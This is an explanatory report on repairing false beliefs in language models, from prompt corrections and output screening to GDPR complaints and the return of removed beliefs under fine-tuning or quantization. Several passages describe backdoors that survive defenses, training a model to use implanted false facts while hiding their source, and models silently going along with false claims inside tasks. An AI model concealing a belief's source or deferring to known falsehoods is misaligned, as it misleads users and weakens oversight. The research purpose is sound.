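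Most existing systems settle such conflicts by a fixed rule, such as always trusting the page. Pham and Tran argue that they need a prior instead, meaning an estimate of how often the pages are right in the application at hand. They score a system by the percentage of questions it gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong, with nothing for abstaining. If $\pi$ is the share of right pages, a fixed rule scores

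$$S(\pi) = \pi\,S(1) + (1 - \pi)\,S(0),$$

where $S(1)$ is its score on right pages and $S(0)$ its score on wrong ones. This is a straight line. A rule that scores 70 on right pages and −60 on wrong ones gets 57 where nine pages in ten are right, but only 5 where half of them are. A system that knows $\pi$ can choose the best policy for each situation, so it never has to do worse than any fixed rule.

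The GRACE benchmark repeats the same question with right, missing, wrong or competing facts in the prompt. On a Qwen model, the methods that generally followed the supplied facts scored between 64 and 72 when the facts were right and between −57 and −74 when they were wrong. Two methods that relied first on the model's memory avoided most of the loss from wrong facts, but scored only 40 and 1 when the facts were right.

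How much a retrieved page disagrees with a model's memory doesn't show which one to believe. AdaCAD gives the page more weight the more the page changes the model's predictions. When the page was wrong, the average weight was 0.375 if the model's own answer was right and 0.367 if it wasn't. In 267 cases where Llama knew the answer and the page was wrong, it answered wrongly 69.7% of the time with AdaCAD and 19.9% of the time without it. FIDES bases half of its conflict score on the same measure of disagreement, so it probably has the same problem. Ye and colleagues' system also considers whether the model seems able to answer from memory. In their own tests, misleading passages overrode the model's knowledge much less often with this system, but on GRACE it scored 17.0 overall, lower than the plain model's 27.5.

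Pham and Tran's system asks the model six times to write short notes on what it knows. A small trained network uses the repetitions, among other signals, to estimate how likely each note is to be true. The model then gives one answer from the supplied facts and one from its notes, and a selector picks between them or abstains, depending on $\pi$. With Qwen, the system scored 45.3 and the best existing method scored 29.4. With Llama, the scores were 35.0 and 27.5. When Pham and Tran compared results across different mixtures of right and wrong contexts, they set $\pi$ to its true value. An operator would have to estimate it, perhaps by checking a sample of retrieved pages.

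The argument is convincing for an assistant that answers all sorts of questions from the open web. It matters less when the operator has already found the falsehood. If the model's memory of baking temperatures is right 5% of the time, the fixed rule "follow the cookbook on baking temperatures" is also the policy that follows from any sensible prior.

A prior on the retrieved pages may not be enough before anyone has found the falsehood. The notes method treats repetition as a sign of knowledge, and the cake model would probably write "450°F" in all six versions. The operator needs a low estimate of how reliable the model's memory is on that one topic, but nothing in the model's behaviour would suggest that the estimate should be low.

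### Three ways to word a correction

The bakery chain could use a system prompt to warn the model that some of its information about baking is wrong. It could state the correction: "Cakes bake at 350°F." Or it could add reasons, such as that at 450°F the outside burns before the middle sets, and explain what the correction means for recipes and oven code.

The general warning is the weakest, because the model has to find the error using the same memory that contains it. Slocum's document-trained models mostly kept their false claims after such a warning. A stated correction at least supplies the answer, so it should be enough when a customer asks for the temperature directly.

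Supplying a corrected fact works less well for indirect questions, which take several steps to answer. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Knowledge Injection for In-Context Knowledge Editing*, Wang, Su and colleagues (2025) gave changed facts to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and asked it 300 such questions, such as what job the spouse of the person who wrote *Three Sisters* has. Supplying the changed facts could cut accuracy by more than 80%. The team also compared the model's steps before and after the change. These should have stayed the same (author, then spouse, then job), but no existing method scored above 0.65 for similarity, where 1 means identical. The model often stopped working through the question and turned to the conflict between the new fact and its memory.

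DecKER has the model plan its reasoning with blanks in place of the facts. A program then fills each blank, using the list of corrections if one applies and the model's memory otherwise. To estimate a bakery's electricity bill, the model would first write that cakes bake at [blank] and that an oven at [blank] uses a certain amount of power. The correction can't disrupt the plan because the model has already written it. Accuracy fell only slightly with this method. It doesn't change the model's weights, but it requires building software around the model, not just writing a better prompt.

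Slocum's prompted models did better on related tasks than the model Wang and colleagues tested. Slocum's prompts were elaborate and chosen for persuasiveness, which is some evidence for including reasons and consequences, but Slocum's model was also much larger.

Including reasons with a correction should help most when a customer argues back. Slocum's prompted models often gave in, and a model given only the correct temperature has little basis for answering a customer who insists that every professional kitchen bakes at 450°F. What the cake model learned in training would also support the customer's claim. Slocum's team found evidence more persuasive in a search result than in a system prompt, so a bakery that can use both should probably put the short correction in the prompt and the evidence in the document store.

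There is very little evidence on long conversations. Slocum's debates lasted four turns, and Sutradhar and Roger challenged their models only twice, while a customer planning a wedding cake might exchange dozens of messages with the assistant. The correction stays at the top as the conversation gets longer. If the model repeats the false figure of 450°F once, or the customer keeps mentioning it, the figure appears more often in the text the model reads, and *Whose Facts Win?* found that repetition gives a claim more influence. Repeating the correction just before the latest question would be a simple precaution, though it needs testing.

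### Routine tasks

Customers also ask for work based on text that contains the error. A baker might paste in notes with the wrong temperature and ask for a recipe card. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this situation in *Knowing but Not Correcting*, using 300 false claims from 21 subject areas. They showed each claim to a model by itself, and then inside a task with background, a required format and an instruction that discouraged extra comments. The suppression rate in the table is the share of claims that a model corrected when shown them alone but went along with inside a task.

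| Model | Corrected alone | Corrected inside a task | Suppression rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 96.3% | 10.0% | 89.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 93.7% | 15.0% | 84.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.0% | 13.7% | 82.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 92.0% | 17.3% | 81.2% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 96.3% | 50.7% | 47.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 97.0% | 52.3% | 46.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0% | 68.3% | 31.0% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 98.7% | 79.7% | 19.3% |

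Knowing the facts did little to prevent suppression. GPT-5.1 and Llama 3.1 corrected the same share of claims when the claims were presented alone, but their suppression rates differed widely. These rates probably overstate how often a single request would suppress a correction, because the team tried up to ten versions of each task, and the median number needed to make a model comply was between one and four. A model told not to add comments is also, in a sense, following instructions when it leaves out a correction, but many real requests ask for only the finished text.

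The team then compared 134 pairs of responses from Qwen3.5-9B. The model assigned the false words about the same probability in both settings, which suggests that it still registered the error. In the early layers, however, its attention to the claim was only about 0.6 times as strong when the claim was part of a task. By the middle layers, its activations differed clearly depending on whether it would correct the claim or comply. Attention to the claim more than recovered in the late layers, but too late to change the response. The researchers calculated the average difference between the two kinds of activation and added it to the model's activations at a middle layer. This raised Qwen3.5-9B's correction rate from zero to 58.2%.

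That repair needs access to the network. A customer can only add an instruction, for example that the model must point out a wrong temperature even when the user wants only the recipe card. Chen, Qian and colleagues improved their results with an override instruction, which suggests that this would help somewhat. The cake model is in a worse position than any model in the table, because it agrees with the mistake in the baker's notes and only the system prompt contradicts it.

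Some small models fail to detect false premises even when the prompt contains no other task. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested a model that runs on users' own devices with 110 questions built on false premises, such as the existence of something that doesn't exist. The model made up answers to 69.1% of them. It wrongly refused only 0.7% of ordinary questions, so it was not too cautious in general.

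### Making a prompt fact act like a learned one

A correction in the prompt would be much more useful if the model treated it as something it had always known. In November 2026, Sutradhar and Roger trained Qwen3-8B to do roughly this with facts placed in a tag, although they wanted to make models believe false things during safety tests.

They also had to teach the model when not to use the tag. Some training documents described true facts, so that the model would not learn to treat the tag as a sign of falsehood. Other examples were ordinary requests with no tag, an empty tag or an unrelated fact, and the model learned to answer these as it had before. Its scores on three general tests hardly changed. It also remained good at telling real things from invented ones, an ability that training on documents about a single false fact had damaged.

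When estimating quantities or working out consequences, the model used the tagged fact almost as often as document-trained models did, but on practical tasks such as debugging code it more often mentioned where the fact came from. The researchers added a round of reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for using the fact without mentioning the tag. The model then mentioned the tag less often, but the researchers caution that they had trained it on the same behavior they were measuring.

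An operator correcting a real error doesn't need the model to hide the correction's source. It does no harm if the assistant tells a customer that the bakery's guidelines give 350°F, and hiding the source makes a wrong correction harder to spot. The operator does need the model to use the correction everywhere and to stand by it. The tag helped a good deal with the first but less with the second, because the model still tended to give in to sceptical users.

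Only someone with access to the weights can do this training, but they need to do it just once. A provider could then offer the tag to all its customers, and each could use it to correct its own facts in seconds. The tag would work equally well for a customer who wanted the assistant to believe something false.

### Detecting and undoing a correction in the prompt

Users usually can't see the system prompt, so they can't tell whether an operator has used it to correct the model or to mislead them. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *How to Make LLMs Forget*, tried to detect such changes from the outside. Using only the ten most probable next tokens and their probabilities, they could tell whether somebody had altered a fact through the prompt, with an F1 score above 80%. (F1 combines the share of alterations that a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are right.)

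They could also reverse the change by tuning special tokens. When added to the input, these tokens made a model ignore the altered fact and give its original answer, with more than 80% accuracy across several models. This is useful against a malicious operator, but the method doesn't depend on the altered fact being false, so the same tokens would presumably bring back the cake model's 450°F. Like the masks that undid ROME's edits, the tokens show that the old answer can still be recovered after the change.

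### Screening and blocking answers

The last chance to stop a false claim is after the model has written it. A screen is a program that checks each answer, then lets it through, replaces it or asks the model to try again. The simplest screens look for particular words. To catch the false claim that cakes bake at 450°F, a bakery's screen could look for "450°F" near "cake". It would miss "232°C", "a very hot oven" and a temperature inside code, and it might block a good recipe that mentions cake but gives 450°F for pizza.

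A second language model can check the meaning instead, preferably with the cookbook page included in its prompt. It should not be another copy of the cake model, which would also accept 450°F. Checking every answer also costs money and makes the customer wait.

Blocking works better for some false answers than others. A customer who asks for a baking temperature still needs one after a wrong answer is blocked, so the filter should also trigger a new search and a new answer. If a model falsely accuses someone of a crime, showing no answer is much better than showing the accusation. Most of the legal disputes have been about false claims like this, and about whether blocking them is enough.

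### Correction duties in data-protection law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to keep personal data accurate and gives people the right to have errors corrected. In April 2024 noyb, a privacy organisation founded by the Austrian activist Max Schrems, complained that ChatGPT got a public figure's date of birth wrong. Schrems confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was the public figure. According to noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025), OpenAI replied that it couldn't correct the date and could only block the data on certain prompts.

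The second complaint, from March 2025, concerns a much worse error. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT about himself and read that he had murdered two of his children and been sentenced to 21 years in prison. The story was invented, but it included the correct number and sex of his children and his correct home town. noyb asked the Norwegian regulator to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune the model.

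By then ChatGPT had stopped telling the story, because it had begun to search the web when users asked who somebody was. In its reply, which the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reproduces, OpenAI also said that the complaint was about a version that had since gained online search. Retrieval had at least fixed ChatGPT's answer to the direct question, but noyb objects that the false data may still be inside the model, and that the law covers data a company processes internally as well as data it shows to the public.

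However, there may be nothing in the weights to delete. Holmen's story looks like a guess rather than an implanted belief, since it doesn't seem to come from a false document about him. In *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (October 2026), Jansen asks whether an invented statement about a real person counts as personal data, a question that comes before any duty to correct it. In Jansen's analysis, the answer depends on whether the statement appears factual or fictional, and the murder story plainly read as fact.

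No regulator has yet decided either complaint. In September 2024, the Austrian authority concluded that it was not solely responsible for the first. According to noyb's log of the proceedings, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, that complaint was with a complaint-handling unit of the Irish Data Protection Commission from January 2025. It was still pending in autumn 2026. The Irish commission also took over the Holmen case, which noyb listed as pending in November 2026.

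Ireland's Data Protection Commission has closed at least one related complaint without a ruling. The complainant, who had gone to the Dutch authority, wanted a copy of all the personal data that OpenAI had used in training. According to the Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025), OpenAI said that its training data is not indexed by person. It could search for a specific identifier, such as an email address, but this would not find every mention of somebody. OpenAI promised to filter the complainant's verified data out of future training runs, which may keep an error out of the next model but does not correct the current one.

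Italy's regulator fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024, mainly over the legal basis for its training data, transparency and age checks. A court in Rome annulled the decision on 18 March 2026. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) reported that the regulator's decision had been the only final GDPR decision in Europe about ChatGPT's launch period, that the court had not yet published its reasons, and that the regulator could still appeal.

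Binns (2024) compares data-protection law with libel law, which varies between countries and focuses on damages for harm already done. Binns suggests that data-protection rights to correction and erasure may protect people better, although researchers are still working out whether it is technically possible for companies to comply.

So far, German civil courts have moved faster than the data-protection authorities. Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI (Regional Court Hamburg)* reports that in September 2025 a court barred xAI from spreading a false statement about the association Campact through the account of its chatbot Grok. In May 2026 a Munich court granted an injunction to the companies that Google's summaries had confused with others. *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the court treated the summaries as Google's own words rather than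 as links to other people's. According to Security Management, Google told reporters that it would appeal. Both orders forbid a company to publish particular claims, so a company can probably comply by screening its output, even if the model's weights still contain those claims.

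## How a removed belief can return

A belief removed by changing a model's weights can return when the weights change again. This is called relearning when later training causes it, whether or not anyone intends it. Rounding the weights to save memory can also bring the belief back, without any training.

| Route | What happens | Who can cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate relearning | Someone fine-tunes the repaired model on a few false examples | Anyone who holds the weights, and customers of a service that offers fine-tuning |
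| Accidental relearning | Someone fine-tunes it on ordinary data that doesn't contain the false claim | The same people, without meaning to |
| Lower precision | Someone rounds the weights so that the model needs less memory | The developer, a company that hosts the model, or anyone who downloads it |
| Fresh data | The developer trains on new text that still contains the false claim | The developer, and indirectly anyone who can get text into the training data |

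The bakery chain can't do any of this through a system prompt, but its provider can, and may not tell the chain.

A repair stored as a separate LoRA add-on is even easier to undo, because anyone with the files can leave the add-on out. *BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026) presents this as an advantage of its unlearning method, since a developer can easily go back to the original model.

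### Comparing with a clean model

A repaired cake model may answer "450°F" again after a handful of false recipes even if the repair had removed the belief, because training can teach almost any model a falsehood. All eight models that Tian and Rizoiu trained on false capitals came to favour them. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) trained Qwen3-14B on documents about six false facts, one of them that Queen Elizabeth II wrote a Python textbook. The model's belief levelled off after only about a third of the training.

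Fast relearning is therefore evidence of suppression only if the repaired model learns the falsehood faster than a clean reference model does. Suppose a developer trains both models on the same false documents about baking cakes and records how often each answers "450°F". The numbers in this example are invented.

| False documents seen | Clean model | Repaired model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
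| 250 | 0% | 20% |
| 500 | 1% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 3% | 75% |
| 4,000 | 50% | 88% |
| 8,000 | 85% | 90% |

The repaired model reaches 50% after 500 documents and the clean one after 4,000, so the repaired model probably kept something that made the falsehood easier to learn. If the clean model had also reached 50% after 500 documents, the repaired model's curve would not be evidence of this. The developer also has to compare the two models early, because they are almost level by 8,000 documents.

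A model that has unlearned something can relearn it more or less readily than a model retrained without it. *UNO* (2025) compared the two using image generators that had unlearned one kind of picture. The unlearned models relearned that kind less readily than the retrained model on handwritten digits, but all of them relearned it more readily on photographs of celebrities. Each result comes from a single run.

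The number of training steps a model takes to relearn a removed belief is hard to interpret without testing a model that never had the belief. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), models relearned a secret in one to three training steps after various edits meant to remove it, and the unedited model needed two. The paper concludes that the edits hadn't removed the secret. A probe supports this conclusion, because it could still detect the secret in an edited model's activations. The step counts add little evidence, since a model that had never seen the secret might also have learned it in a few steps.

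### Backdoors that came back

In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) used image classifiers to run the comparison with a clean model. They planted backdoors activated by a trigger in the image, then applied several published repairs, after which the classifiers rarely responded to the trigger. Next they trained each classifier for five more passes over 1,000 images. Most of these were ordinary, and the number with the trigger was less than 1% of the number used to plant the backdoor.

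After the extra training, the trigger worked again about 82% of the time with one of the best repairs and 85% with another. Clean classifiers given the same training still rarely responded to the trigger, so the repaired ones must have kept part of the backdoor.

Training the classifier on triggered images with their correct labels was one repair that did hold. Min and colleagues call it impractical because a defender seldom knows the trigger. An operator who has found a false belief does know the claim, so they can use the nearest equivalent, which is counter-training on "cakes bake at 350°F". There is therefore some reason to hope that counter-training resists relearning better than repairs that don't use the correct answer. The analogy is loose, though, because a trigger is one fixed pattern, while a belief about baking can affect recipes, code and cost estimates.

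The researchers explain the difference by how far each repair moved the weights. They drew a straight line from the backdoored classifier's weights to the repaired one's and measured how well the backdoor worked at points along it. The weak repairs left the weights so close to the backdoored model's that a little training restored the backdoor. The successful repair moved the weights further, and the researchers' own method imitates this by pushing them further along the line.

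The researchers also reactivated backdoors without changing the weights, by slightly altering the input images. The first version of this attack fooled clean classifiers too, so fooling a repaired model didn't prove that its backdoor had survived. They therefore added a penalty for alterations that also worked on a properly repaired model.

### Accidental relearning

Ordinary fine-tuning is a bigger worry for most operators because they do it routinely. Earlier researchers had removed a model's knowledge of business and found that fine-tuning the model on chemistry could bring that knowledge back. The usual explanation was that training on related topics revives forgotten material, and results on the BLUR benchmark seemed to confirm this.

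*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found a flaw in that evidence. BLUR's sets of related text were larger than its sets of unrelated text, so models trained on them for longer. When the team gave every set the same number of training steps and recorded the highest recovery during training, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. For a model that had forgotten facts about Harry Potter, "Lorem ipsum" filler text restored about as much as passages about Harry Potter did.

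The team then tested whether sentence structure mattered more than topic. They made Llama 2 forget ten invented authors and tried to bring back the authors' full names with two kinds of harmless training data. One kind asked other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born. The other asked for the full names of different authors, in nearly the same words as the forgotten questions. They measured the similarity of two sentences as

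$$\text{Sim}(s_1, s_2) = 1 - \frac{d(s_1, s_2)}{\max(|s_1|, |s_2|)},$$

where $d$ is the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one sentence into the other, and $|s|$ is a sentence's length. The questions about different authors averaged 0.45 on this scale, and the questions about the same authors 0.23.

The similarly worded questions consistently restored more of the names than the questions about the same authors did. After 50 steps of unlearning by gradient ascent, a few updates on the similarly worded questions brought forgotten names back, while the questions about the same authors restored none, even though they contained the missing names. The team's measurements suggest that this happens because, in the unlearned model, training on similarly worded sentences changes the weights in nearly the same direction as training on the forgotten sentences would.

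A clean reference model matters less in this experiment because a model that had never learned a name like "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti" is very unlikely to produce it after training on text about other people. False beliefs are easier to guess. If a bakery fine-tunes a repaired model on true sentences such as "Bread bakes at 425°F", and the model then gives 450°F as the temperature for baking cakes, the old belief may have returned or the model may have extended the pattern in the new sentences.

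Yoon and colleagues reduced the problem by paraphrasing the forget set into many sentence structures before unlearning. This also made forgetting faster and less damaging to the model's other abilities.

Some repairs survive further training. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, the secret's probability in the edited model was still below 0.3% after fifty steps of training on background text that never showed it. Tian and Rizoiu's counter-trained Llama and Gemma models also gave no false capitals after further training on text that didn't mention the affected countries.

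Knowledge edits often weaken when a model is trained further. Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, compared 254 combinations of model, editing method and later training. After 1,000 AlphaEdit edits to Llama 2, the new answer was more probable than the old one for 99.1% of the facts. LoRA fine-tuning on common-sense questions reduced this to 52.4%. The same training did not weaken the same kind of edits in GPT-J.

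MEMIT's edits generally survived fine-tuning better than AlphaEdit's. Cheng and colleagues suggest this is because AlphaEdit, to protect the model's existing knowledge, writes to directions which that knowledge hardly uses, and nothing discourages later training from changing them. Fine-tuning only the unedited layers removed more edits than fine-tuning every layer, so freezing the edited layers wouldn't protect a correction.

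### Rounding the weights

Companies often store weights with fewer bits, typically 8 or 4 instead of 16, so that a model runs on cheaper hardware. This is called quantization. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, describe the simplest form, which rounds each weight $w$ to the nearest multiple of a step $\Delta$:

$$Q(w) = \Delta \cdot \text{Round}\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right), \qquad \Delta = \frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}},$$

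where $N$ is the number of bits. If the largest weight in a group is 200, the step is 25 at 4 bits and about 1.56 at 8 bits. Suppose unlearning moves a weight from 30 to 33. At 4 bits both values round to 25, so the change vanishes. At 8 bits they round to 29.7 and 32.8, so most of it survives. Unlearning usually makes small changes in order to protect the model's other knowledge, and rounding can therefore turn the unlearned model back into something close to the original.

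The experiment tested models that had unlearned the Harry Potter novels. One score measures how closely a model reproduces the text, and the other measures how well it answers questions about the content.

| Model | Text, full precision → 4 bits | Questions, full precision → 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Never unlearned | 99.8 → 85.3 | 59.4 → 36.8 |
| Retrained without the novels | 14.3 → 13.6 | 28.9 → 24.1 |
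| Gradient ascent with a retain set | 0.0 → 17.9 | 2.9 → 33.7 |
| NPO with a retain set | 0.4 → 66.0 | 13.4 → 31.9 |

The retrained model, which had never read the novels, serves as the reference. Rounding lowered both of its scores, so the unlearned models' gains must have come from what unlearning had left in their weights. The question scores are more relevant to false beliefs. Both unlearned models scored much lower than the retrained model on the questions before rounding, but higher than it afterwards. Across the methods that tried to protect other knowledge, models kept an average of 21% of the material they were meant to forget when run at full precision, and 83% when rounded to 4 bits. Rounding to 8 bits changed little.

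How the repair is stored also matters. Khan and Sohel (2026), in *DurableUn*, stored the unlearning in a LoRA add-on and simulated rounding the add-on's weights to 4 bits. When the unlearning used gradient ascent, rounding raised accuracy on the forgotten facts from 2.8% to 26.2%. The effect disappeared when they merged the add-on into the model before rounding. Their own method kept accuracy on the forgotten facts at 4.4%, but the model also lost nearly all the facts it should have kept, with accuracy on them at only 4.7%.

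Other recent methods hold up better after rounding. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports a text score of 5.8 on news articles after 4-bit rounding, compared with 20.1 for a retrained model. *KUDA* (2026) found no consistent return of forgotten knowledge at 4 or 8 bits. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) reduces the return by searching for weights where small changes have little effect on forgetting. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) proposes LoRA as a remedy. Rounding looks like the easiest of the four routes to close.

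Rounding may be less likely to undo counter-training than unlearning. Zhang and colleagues note that common unlearning tests use learning rates of 0.00001 or less, while the original training of Llama 3 8B peaked at 0.0003. A developer who counter-trains at an ordinary learning rate will probably change the weights more, and larger changes are more likely to survive rounding.

### When the falsehood is still in the data

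Training a repaired model on newly collected web pages may teach it the falsehood again. Churina and colleagues continued pretraining on text that contained false statements, but they started from ordinary pretrained models. Their experiment therefore doesn't show whether a repaired model would need less exposure to learn the falsehood than an ordinary model would.

A new model trained from scratch doesn't inherit the repair. Editing "vegetative electron microscopy" out of GPT-3, for example, would not have stopped later models from learning the phrase. To prevent that, the developer would have had to remove the bad documents from the training data or keep the corrective ones in it.

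### Methods built to resist relearning

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, looked for a reason why unlearning is so easy to reverse. Ordinary unlearning mostly changes a model's activations along the few dominant directions, where they vary most, and relearning quickly reverses those changes. Under simplifying assumptions, the share of the change along a direction that relearning reverses is about

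$$1 - e^{-c\sigma^2 T},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is how much the activations vary along that direction, $T$ is the number of relearning steps and $c$ is a constant. If relearning has reversed 90% of the change along a dominant direction, it has reversed only about 2% along a direction with a hundredth of the variance. So the team removed the dominant directions from the activations before calculating the unlearning loss, a method they call MCU. They also combined it with CIR, an earlier method that removes dominant directions from the weight updates.

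The methods were tested on questions about hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. After unlearning, each model was fine-tuned on 80% of the forgotten material and tested on the other 20%, so the training data didn't contain the answers to the test questions. RMU and MLP Breaking are existing methods that disrupt the model's activations on the material to be forgotten. The last column gives the score on MMLU, a general knowledge exam.

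| Method | Accuracy after unlearning | Accuracy after relearning | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6% | – | 65.1% |
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 52.8% |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 31.7% | 43.3% | 64.7% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% | 61.8% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 65.0% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 64.7% |

Relearning almost completely undid both of the older methods. The best combination lost only 5.7 points and barely damaged general knowledge. MCU seems to work mainly as an addition to CIR, since RMU with MCU still rose to 53.9%. *Spectral Unlearning* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also reports less recovery with a different approach, which updates each weight matrix as a whole instead of number by number.

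A model can also resist relearning because it has stopped working. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) tested relearning on a set of unlearned Llama models. A model unlearned with RMU regained 27 percentage points of accuracy, while models whose general behaviour had collapsed regained little. A low recovery figure is therefore informative only alongside evidence that the model can still learn and answer other things.

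### The pull of earlier training

These results raise the question of where a model drifts when later training disturbs it. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, propose that it drifts back towards what most of its training taught, a tendency they call elasticity. They treat a language model as a program that compresses all its training text. When a small new dataset disturbs it, they derive, the model's fit to each earlier dataset changes in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. They compare this to springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches a weak spring further than a stiff one:

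$$F \propto |D_i| \cdot \Delta D_{\text{KL}}.$$

The size of a dataset, $|D_i|$, corresponds to stiffness, and $\Delta D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the model's output has moved relative to that dataset. If pretraining used 10,000 times as much text as a repair, a disturbance would affect the repair 10,000 times as much as it affects the pretraining.

In the experiments, fine-tuned behaviour did fade quickly at first and then more slowly as the model approached its pretrained behaviour. The effect was stronger in larger models and those with more pretraining. The derivation assumes that the model compresses all the datasets together, but real training uses them one after another, so the derivation predicts the direction of the drift more reliably than its size.

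In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two assistants on harmless instructions and found that examples requiring large weight changes moved the assistants closer to their pretrained state than examples requiring moderate ones. Harmful requests succeeded against the Qwen model 2.1% of the time before fine-tuning, 5.8% after training on the moderate-change examples, and 18.4% after training on the large-change ones. Many of the large-change examples had much shorter answers than the assistant would normally give. Leaving out large-change examples might also protect a factual correction. The study measured how truthfully the assistants answered questions, but not whether a correction to a particular fact survives.

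Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, model the drift step by step. They studied refusals, misalignment and the sentiment of generated text, but the mathematics can also describe a true and a false answer. Let $\pi^+$ be the probability that the model answers truly and $\pi^-$ the probability that it answers falsely. In the simplest version of their model, the push towards the truth is proportional to

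$$\underbrace{-\pi^+\sum_i (q_i^+)^2 + \pi^-\sum_i (q_i^-)^2}_{\text{rebound}} + \underbrace{\sum_i (q_i^+ - q_i^-)\,p_i}_{\text{drive}}.$$

Here $q_i^+$ and $q_i^-$ are the shares of the true and false answers that begin with token $i$, and $p_i$ is the share of answers in the new training text that begin with it. Suppose a repaired cake model gives the true answer 95% of the time, and each answer has only one possible opening. The rebound is then −0.95 + 0.05 = −0.90, a push back towards the falsehood. If the new text always gives the true answer, the drive is 1 and the total is +0.10. If the new text favours neither answer, the drive is 0 and the total is −0.90.

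Now suppose the true answer has ten equally likely openings. The sum of squares for the true answers falls from 1 to 0.1, and the rebound shrinks to −0.095 + 0.05 = −0.045. A correction written in varied wording should therefore last longer. In the team's experiments on safety training, narrower training data produced a stronger rebound, which is consistent with this prediction.

In this account, unlike in elasticity, the rebound opposes whichever answer currently dominates, true or false, and the formula doesn't include the size of the pretraining data. Huang and colleagues also predict that a model relearns a behaviour faster the second time, which they confirmed in all three of their settings. A removed falsehood would therefore return faster than the model first learned it, but a second round of correction should also work faster than the first.

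### Which way the pull points for a false belief

On the elasticity account, later changes to a model tend to pull it back toward what it learned in pretraining. The cake model learned the correct temperature, 350°F, from a vast amount of ordinary text and learned 450°F only later, from 40,000 documents, so further changes should move it back toward 350°F. If a model learned a falsehood in pretraining, as some did with "vegetative electron microscopy", further changes would tend to undo the correction.

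Experiments on knowledge edits partly support the idea that a removed belief can return. In *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025), researchers used the editing method ROME to replace a model's answer "Microsoft" with "Apple", after which the model gave "Apple" a probability of 99.2%. After one and a half passes of further training on other text, "Apple" was no longer among the three most probable answers. Facts from the model's original training lasted much better, even though the model had given them a probability of only about 60%.

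The best evidence on beliefs learned from text goes against elasticity. Tian and Rizoiu's Qwen models had learned the true capitals in pretraining and the false ones afterwards, so elasticity predicts that replay would help the truth, but replay increased the number of false answers. Perhaps many near-identical statements about each country had outweighed what the models learned about its capital in pretraining. Elasticity may also describe broad habits, such as refusing harmful requests, better than it describes single facts. A developer shouldn't count on drift to finish a repair, even when the model learned the truth in pretraining.

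Nearly all the relearning experiments concern secrets, copyrighted books, invented people or hazardous knowledge. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues cite models that repeated a fabricated disease as a reason to develop unlearning, but they tested their method on invented authors, novels, news articles and private data. Rounding the weights should have the same effect on false beliefs, because it depends only on the size of the weight changes. Relearning tests for false beliefs should also need a clean model.

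Models may well relearn a corrected falsehood and a forgotten secret at different speeds. The falsehood could take longer because it would have to displace a true answer. None of these studies corrected a false belief, then retrained the model on the same falsehood and compared it with a clean model. Nor did any test whether 4-bit rounding undoes counter-training, or whether true sentences similar in form to the old falsehood can bring it back. Slocum's cake documents would suit all three experiments, since the original Llama 3.3 could serve as the clean model.

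## How an operator can check that the repair worked

An operator who has repaired the cake model has to check it before those experiments are done. They have to show that the model gives 350°F again, that it makes the right decisions when they depend on the temperature, that the repair broke nothing else, and that it lasts. It makes sense to test in that order, because a model that can't state the temperature will write safe oven code only by luck.

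### A test plan

Somebody who did not make the repair should write the questions. The people who wrote the corrective documents would probably reuse their wording when asking about the temperature, and Tian and Rizoiu's results suggest that models do best on questions worded like their training sentences. Real customer requests are a better source. The repair team shouldn't see the questions until it has finished, and the operator should decide beforehand how many failures are acceptable.

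| To be shown | What to test | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| The true answer is back | Direct questions in many wordings and languages, and objections from a sceptical customer | A trusted cookbook |
| Dependent decisions are right | Recipes, oven code and cost estimates | Answers worked out by hand from 350°F |
| Nothing else broke | Neighbouring facts, unrelated subjects, required formats and refusals | The model before the repair |
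| The result lasts | The same questions after rounding, fine-tuning and updates, and a relearning test | The first day's results, and a clean model for relearning |

Graders should record whether each response to a direct question gives the true figure, the old false one, some other figure or no answer. The operator should also ask the model whether the old figure, 450°F, is correct, because the models that Davidson and colleagues retrained gave the new answer but still confirmed the old one.

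The decision tests should include some tasks that don't depend on the temperature, such as working out how much batter fits a tin. If the model fails those as well, the repair has probably impaired its performance in general. The operator should ask the model to state the temperature first in only some of the tasks, because that instruction can itself bring a false belief into an answer.

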